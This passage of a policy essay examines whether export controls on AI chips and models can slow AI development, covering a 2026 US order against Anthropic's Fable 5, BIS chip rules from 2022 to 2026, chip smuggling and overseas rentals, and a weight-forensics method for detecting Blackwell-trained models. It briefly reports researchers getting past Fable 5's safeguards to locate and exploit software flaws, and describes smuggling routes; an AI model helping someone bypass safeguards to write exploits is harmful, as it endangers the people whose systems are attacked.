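An average lag of a few months can thus hide a large difference in the hardest work. (The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.) But the closed models' lead is little comfort to someone worried about break-ins, because an attacker doesn't need the best model. One that sometimes breaks into a poorly defended network by itself is already dangerous.

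### Attempts to control the models themselves

If chip controls can't contain finished models, a government might try to restrict the models themselves. The closest precedent, US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, is discouraging. The United States treated encryption as a munition, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions, partly under pressure from industry.

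In January 2025 the Biden administration put AI model weights under export control for the first time. Its rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before the main obligations took effect. The rule would have helped stop companies from sending their weights to restricted countries, but it did not cover models that anyone could already download.

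The government tried again in June 2026, this time with a single company. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the law and security site Lawfare, call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it.

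The government has not published its letter, and accounts of its reasons differ. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it point out software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same, including one from Moonshot. If so, foreigners could still get elsewhere what the order denied them, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it.

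The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. While the restrictions were in place, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access, for testing, to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

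The episode showed that a government can cut the world off from a closed model within hours, because the model runs on computers that the company controls. The government could not have done this to Kimi K3 once people had the weights. The order also did little to slow development. Anthropic could still train models, except to the extent that the order kept its foreign staff from using the newest ones, and competitors at home and abroad carried on as before.

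Such orders may even speed up the spread they are meant to prevent. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, which is surely right for abilities that open models already have.

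### How much delay control over chips can buy

The formula for falling compute also gives the delay that controls cause. A developer left with 1/R of the leader's compute has to wait until methods have improved by a factor of R, which takes ln R / ln g years, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would wait 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6 and 10 months if g is 16. With a hundredth, it would wait twice as long.

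Open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, which is less than even the shortest of these delays. Their developers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or better methods. They may also be distilling the leaders' models, which the formula does not account for. Distillation would explain how they can follow so closely with fewer chips.

But followers can only distil abilities that another model already has, which helps anyone who wants to slow AI. If chip controls hold back only the followers, the leaders keep producing new models to distil, so the controls would have to hold back the leaders too to cut off the supply. The delay would then depend on how quickly methods improve without larger training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute grows as well.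 On those figures, freezing training compute would cut the pace of frontier progress by nearly half. The estimate is very uncertain, and a freeze on chips might also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

Controlling chips therefore delays abilities that nobody has yet and that take a very large training run to produce. It does much less about abilities already in open-weight models. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which 18 H100s can supply. A chip shortage would limit how many copies people could run at once, but it would not stop a determined group from running one.

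Some dangerous abilities never needed much compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that Ukraine's army uses small models with millions of parameters on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training programs to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied warships. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3 from the same year, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Gupta and Reddie conclude that limits on compute are a poor defence against weapons. That is a good argument against relying on chip controls to prevent misuse, but it has little bearing on whether those controls can slow the development of the largest general models.

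The usefulness of a delay depends on what people do with it. Pilz and colleagues suggest preparing defences in the time between a leading company's discovery of a dangerous ability and its wider spread. A few months may be enough to find and repair many software flaws with the same model that an attacker would later use. But that is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a newly designed pathogen. If a model could help design one, a government would need a far longer delay or a way to keep the model from getting out at all.

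## How United States export controls on AI chips work, 2022–2026

The delay a chip control causes depends on how much computing power a developer can still get compared with the leaders. Since October 2022, American officials have used export law to keep that amount small for Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules and has changed them almost every year. At first it did so mostly because companies had found legal ways around the previous version, but it made some of the changes in 2025 and 2026 because President Trump wanted to let Nvidia sell more.

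### Lists, licences and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology, defined by their technical properties. AI chips are item 3A090 on the list, and computers containing them are item 4A090. Anyone shipping a listed item to a restricted country must first get a licence. Anyone abroad must also get one before passing the item on to another country or to another user in the same country.

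The effect of a licence requirement depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses a licence unless the applicant has an unusually good reason, while under case-by-case review it has no default answer. The first set of controls, announced in the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), applied both policies to American equipment for chip factories in China. Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips faced a presumption of denial, and factories owned by multinationals got case-by-case review.

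TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain foreign goods if their makers used American technology, software or factory tools. Nearly all makers of advanced chips use these, so BIS can apply the rule to almost any advanced chip, even one that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer.

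The Entity List names organisations instead of goods. A supplier may need a licence to send a listed organisation items that unlisted organisations can buy without one. BIS put Huawei on the list in 2019, and in October 2022 it widened the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already listed. It also set a timetable for when a government blocks American inspectors from checking a company. After 60 days without an inspection, BIS puts the company on a warning list, the Unverified List. It can then start another 60-day process to move the company to the Entity List.

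BIS can act quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue rules without the advance notice and public comment that American agencies normally have to provide. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022, some weeks before the general rule.

### How Nvidia designed around the 2022 limits

The measure of chip speed in the American rules is total processing performance (TPP):

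TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed is half as high, and multiplying that by 16 gives the same result, so a company can't lower its chip's TPP by rating it in a different number format. The calculation ignores a shortcut that skips zeros, which lets manufacturers advertise twice the speed.

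The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) calculated a chip's score with the same multiplication, but did not yet use the name for it. It restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and had connections to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and connections that carried 600 gigabytes a second.

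The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one specification. It cut the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower version in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both new chips calculated as fast as the originals. Slower connections hinder large training runs, but engineers can partly make up for this with better software, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

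The 2022 rule also had a geographical gap. It restricted chips going to China, but a Chinese company could generally still have them delivered to a data centre in another country.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped connection speed from the test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. To stop designers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A data-centre chip also needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. If a company divided an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 9,600 into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of only 3,200 but still have a density of 12, so all three would need licences.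 Another band with lower limits covered slower chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. BIS's companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened controls on chipmaking equipment.

The 2023 limits even covered the top gaming card, the RTX 4090. The card has a TPP of about 5,300 in its fastest 8-bit mode, which is too imprecise for most training. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. The restriction applied to one expensive model in a few dozen countries, and cards below the limit remained freely available.

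Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The lower band started at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, so the H20 fell just below both thresholds. But BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, and the H20's was higher than the H100's. Bandwidth matters most in inference, when a model produces its answer one word fragment at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each one.

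| Chip | TPP | Connections (GB a second) | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
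| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance, so the 2023 rule was a real restriction on training. The 2022 rule had only somewhat reduced the connection speed of the chips Chinese buyers could get.

### Memory, equipment and the rest of the world

Chinese companies could also respond by making their own chips. The October 2022 rule had already restricted the supply of American tools to Chinese factories making processors of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer. It had also required Americans to get a licence before helping those factories. Foreign toolmakers could still sell equipment that the American rules did not cover, and Chinese designers could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea.

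In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its control list as item 3A090.c, created two more foreign direct product rules and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The rules exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, so the United States still depended on the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports.

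The memory control had two weaknesses. BIS announced it on 2 December but gave companies until 31 December to comply, which left Chinese buyers time to stock up from Samsung. The control also covered only memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still buy HBM already attached to a processor, such as the 96 gigabytes in each H20.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by ordering AI processors from a foundry such as TSMC through another firm, without saying what the chips were for. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI chips, though TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging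 company vouched for it or its transistor count was below a set limit.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights under export control, would also have required licences for chips worldwide. Eighteen allies could have bought chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China would still have got none. Most other countries would each have had a basic quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to the end of 2027. The quotas would have limited the number of chips in countries from which people might smuggle them to China or rent them to Chinese users.

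Industry and several allied governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It did so without a replacement ready, and BIS took a year and a half to issue one, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### The H20 and H200

The government changed its policy on the H20 twice between April and August 2025, though the chip's design stayed the same. In April it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China now required a licence, as did selling any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

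A larger change came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25 per cent share. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the level at which BIS began restricting chips in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

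AMD's MI325X falls within those limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, whose TPP is about 36,000, exceed them. After the trouble with the H20, BIS limited memory bandwidth as well as calculation.

An exporter has to meet several conditions for case-by-case review:

- *Volume*: the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch.
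- *Supply*: the sale must not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from chips that are as advanced or better and meant for American users.
- *Testing*: an independent American laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment, though it may test a sample instead of every chip.
- *Users*: the chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that such users can't rent them.

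The volume cap allows large exports to China. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. The cap also applies to each product separately, so an exporter with two eligible chip models gets two allowances.

The rule does not mention the 25 per cent. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the administration acted separately on tariffs, using a law that allows them on national security grounds. Only exports from the United States get the more lenient review, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States for testing, where the importer pays the tariff, before it can go on to China. The chips are probably routed this way because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

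The new policy did not cover Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Licence applications for these data centres still faced a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but China then restricted imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In November 2026, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped the licensed shipments and expected no revenue from them in the coming quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

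### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not own a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country. From October 2023, exporters needed a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in China, but the National Law Review notes that this wording did not expressly cover a Malaysian firm that bought the chips itself and rented them to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

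The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. It requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million across all the chips available to those customers. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 330 B200s.

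That is a very small part of a modern data centre. On the assumptions used earlier for frontier runs, 758 H100s could complete about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, less than a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. They could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about eleven weeks. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power at one site for a run of that size, but not for anything close to a frontier run, without the supplier needing a licence under this part of the rule.

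Someone might try to rent just under the limit at many sites. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as sites connected to work as a single pool. A training run spread over ten sites might well make them linked. But if ten unrelated operators each had one customer with 700 chips, none of them would necessarily know about the others. On chips as efficient as those at Abilene, each set of 700 would draw about half a megawatt, far too little to pick out in a satellite image.

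Enforcement therefore depends on records. Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The control also covers chips already abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs a licence if it later starts to serve restricted customers above the threshold. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

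Some of the rule's limits are deliberate. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, does not count. BIS will also consider applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. The rule covers chips that go to data centres abroad or are put to a new use there, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting computers inside the United States, where no export takes place.

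The same rule requires licences for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce can add countries to the list and has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. BIS also tightened the January 2025 foundry rule and formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

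Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power, and has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

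### The declared aims

None of these rules had the aim of slowing AI everywhere. In 2022 BIS said it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The December 2024 rules came closest to an attempt to slow the technology, but only in China. The November 2026 rule has a similar purpose, since BIS wants to undermine the ability of companies from restricted countries to train advanced models on American chips. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also commits the United States to promoting the worldwide adoption of its technology. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

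The H200 policy had more to do with selling chips and staying ahead. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The supply condition protects American AI companies from chip delays caused by Chinese orders. A government trying to slow AI everywhere would have no reason to include it.

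Export law would also be a poor tool for slowing the leading developers. It covers goods and technology that leave the country, move between users abroad or, as with Fable 5, reach foreign nationals. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and export law gives BIS no general power over an American company that trains a model in Tennessee with chips it already has. The government would need a different law to limit such training runs.

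## How much computing power Chinese developers obtained under the controls

By the time BIS restricted rented chips in November 2026, Chinese companies had spent four years getting computing power despite its rules. They had five sources: American chips bought before the limits took effect or that fell just outside them, American chips bought under licence, smuggled chips, machines rented in other countries, and chips made in China. If these sources had supplied about as much as the companies would have bought in a free market, the premise that computing power is too widespread to control would look strong, because the United States would have tried hard to withhold AI chips and failed.

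Nobody publishes a complete account of how much computing power Chinese developers obtained. The estimates for each source of supply come from different years and use different methods, and several rely on unnamed informants, but converting the chips into H100-equivalents by their rated speed makes the estimates roughly comparable.

### Chips bought before the limits or just outside them

Chinese companies bought heavily whenever the rules left a gap. In August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the A800, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 of the chips for delivery that year. Analysts estimated 2024 sales of its successor, the H20, at about a million. A million H20s have the combined rated speed of only about 150,000 H100s, so the chip count overstates how much they added to training, though they were more useful for inference.

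Older chips also stayed useful. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, DeepSeek probably still has stocks of A100s and of Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) called hardware controls futile and presented evidence that Tencent was using restricted chips.

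Even legally sold chips could raise legal problems when used in large numbers. In 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, complained about Tencent's reported use of H20s to train a model called Hunyuan-Large. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports his argument that a cluster big enough for the job would count as a supercomputer under American rules and so face restrictions on its use.

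Epoch AI's ownership data give the best total. Chinese companies owned roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5 per cent of about 16 million. The 800,000 includes Chinese-made chips but leaves out smuggled and rented ones.

A new gap in the controls may have opened since. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card is slow enough to export without a licence. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* repeats the figure. Cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, so three million compliant cards would match the rated speed of at most about 900,000 H100s, and possibly far fewer. They would probably be better at answering users' questions than at large training runs. But if Nvidia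 delivers them all, the orders could add as much rated speed as Chinese companies had openly acquired by the end of 2025.

### What the H200 licences delivered

The American government approved far more H200s than Chinese companies received. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November and the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh (2026) reported. Companies had asked for over 3.4 million. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent got permission for all the 150,000 chips it wanted, but Alibaba got permission for only 75,000 of about 950,000.

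None of the chips had arrived by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped shipping.

The $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia has not said how much came from H200s (Financial Express, 2026). If all of it did, at the price of about $27,000 per chip that Nvidia had reportedly set, the company sold about 90,000. The price comes from ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report relaying Reuters in December 2025. Sales in the previous quarter were less than half as large. Roughly 100,000 chips is therefore a reasonable guess for all licensed sales up to October, about a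 ninth of what BIS had approved by May.

The sale of a chip did not mean that a developer had it running. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for the Chinese government to let them in. One person said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have recorded those sales, or may have recorded them as sales to server makers elsewhere. Reuters' two sources may also have the number wrong.

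If the number is right, the chips would add about three-quarters to the computing power that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. By late 2026, then, the Chinese government was keeping them out because it did not want its industry to depend on American technology. CNA cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that officials might admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. China's restrictions weaken any claim that American rules alone explain why Chinese developers have so few H200s.

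### How many chips smugglers moved

Smugglers need an acceptable buyer and destination on the paperwork, and they must keep the chips at the declared site until the inspection is over. The Information described one method in December 2025, citing six people who knew about DeepSeek's purchases. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested Blackwell servers in South-East Asian data centres. Dealers then took the servers apart, sent them through customs with false declarations and rebuilt them in China. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move than the larger systems. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

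American officials made similar accusations. In February 2026, one told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official would not say how the company had got them.

The best-known estimate of the whole trade comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They had no direct count, so they worked from press reports and other indirect evidence. The width of the range is the most informative part of the result, because it spans everything from a minor problem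 to a serious gap in the controls.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on the CNAS estimates. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports a September analysis by Epoch AI, which found figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At $27,000 each, that would be about 110,000 chips. This covers only one route, but the number is consistent with the middle CNAS estimate.

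In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI a much higher estimate, that about two million advanced chips entered China by deception in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would be worth over $50 billion at H200 prices and would make up more than half of the 3.4 million chips whose owners Epoch AI could not identify or classed as small. Fernholz also reports that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips over those two years, so even if all of them had gone on to China, the other 1.7 million would have had to come from elsewhere. The two million may include much weaker chips, or the article may have misreported the estimate, so the figure is too doubtful to use as a central estimate.

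The prosecutions establish that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but not how much is smuggled in total. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or around 6,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China. The South-East Asian company they allegedly used had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. These charges are allegations, and the company's servers may not all have gone to China.

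Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, could turn out to be a bigger case. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. The American and Singaporean governments have investigated it. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a company linked to a former Megaspeed executive had helped smuggle banned chips to a data centre in Shanghai. Singh says in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Commerce Department has faced criticism for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List.

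If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and rented them to Chinese customers, they count as remote access, which was probably legal at the time. Any chips it shipped to Shanghai count as smuggled. An analyst who estimates suspicious purchases and rented computers separately and then adds the two can easily count the same chips twice.

Street prices show how tight the supply was. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for over 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. That was three times the price a year earlier and about four times what Nvidia had planned to charge for the eight chips. Sellers wanted over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, which is about $375,000 per chip if it also held eight. Buyers with enough money could therefore get restricted chips, but they paid several times what their American competitors did. The Chinese import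 limits must have raised the H200's price, and a worldwide shortage may have raised it further.

### Traces of banned chips in published models

Until late 2026 the claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot depended on officials and unnamed sources. On 12 November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence through Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group. He had found signs of Blackwell chips in the weights of six models that Chinese companies had released since April. The export controls bar Nvidia from selling Blackwells to China.

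The method depends on the random-looking numbers that software assigns to a model's weights before training. A generator produces these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, divides this work among the GPU's processing units, so the number of units determines which weight gets each number.

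Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from DePue. When 48 workers share the job, one of them puts its numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 units and Blackwells have 148 or 152, so each leaves a different arrangement.

Training changes most of a model's weights, but some keep their starting values. For instance, training may not change the weights for words and symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced the unchanged weights, then tested each candidate on weights he had left out of the search.

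The match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is very hard to explain as chance. Unmodified PyTorch reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit on a Blackwell chip, but none on an H100. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the Blackwell failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A rented Blackwell system matched all 13 rows tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct every time.

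AMD's MI300X might leave the same arrangement if a user switched on only 148 or 152 of its 304 units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash using small differences in how Nvidia and AMD chips do arithmetic. Of the 377 values where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't make that test work for the other five models, but he thinks AMD is very unlikely because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. The United States also restricts the AMD chip, as The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes, so its use would not be an innocent explanation.

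The study offers much weaker evidence about what happened after a developer created the starting weights, since the developer could then train on other machines. As DePue's report acknowledges, the weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. A Blackwell in Thailand leaves the same pattern as one in Inner Mongolia. The six models don't represent six separate training runs, because Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3.

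Outside checking has been limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but he didn't name them, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The newest models he examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still carried Hopper patterns, so not every developer had access to Blackwells. The method may also stop working soon. DePue found no such signature in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and any developer who has read about the technique can overwrite the unused values.

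DePue's estimate of how many chips the models needed matters more to whether computing power could be controlled. If the machines that created the weights also did the training, he thinks five runs took about 12,000 Blackwells, including about 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These estimates are rough, and his range for V4-Flash runs from 250 to 4,500. But 12,000 B200s equal only about 27,000 H100s, less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To keep Moonshot and DeepSeek from training these models on Blackwells, the United States would have had to block even this small number of chips, and controls that kept out 99 per cent of the chips Chinese buyers wanted could still fail to do that.

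### Renting computers abroad

Chinese developers could also rent Blackwells in other countries, which required no false customs forms and was apparently legal under American law until November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* cites a recent deal between Tencent and Oracle as an example. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had used both routes, acquiring some Blackwell servers and gaining access to others in Thailand.

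The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports the figures from Nikkei Asia. The 2027 forecast was made before the new rule had any effect, so it could be much too high.

A single rental arrangement can supply a large amount of computing power. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At the B200's rated speed, they equal about 82,000 H100s, compared with about 81,000 for Huawei's big data centre at Horinger.

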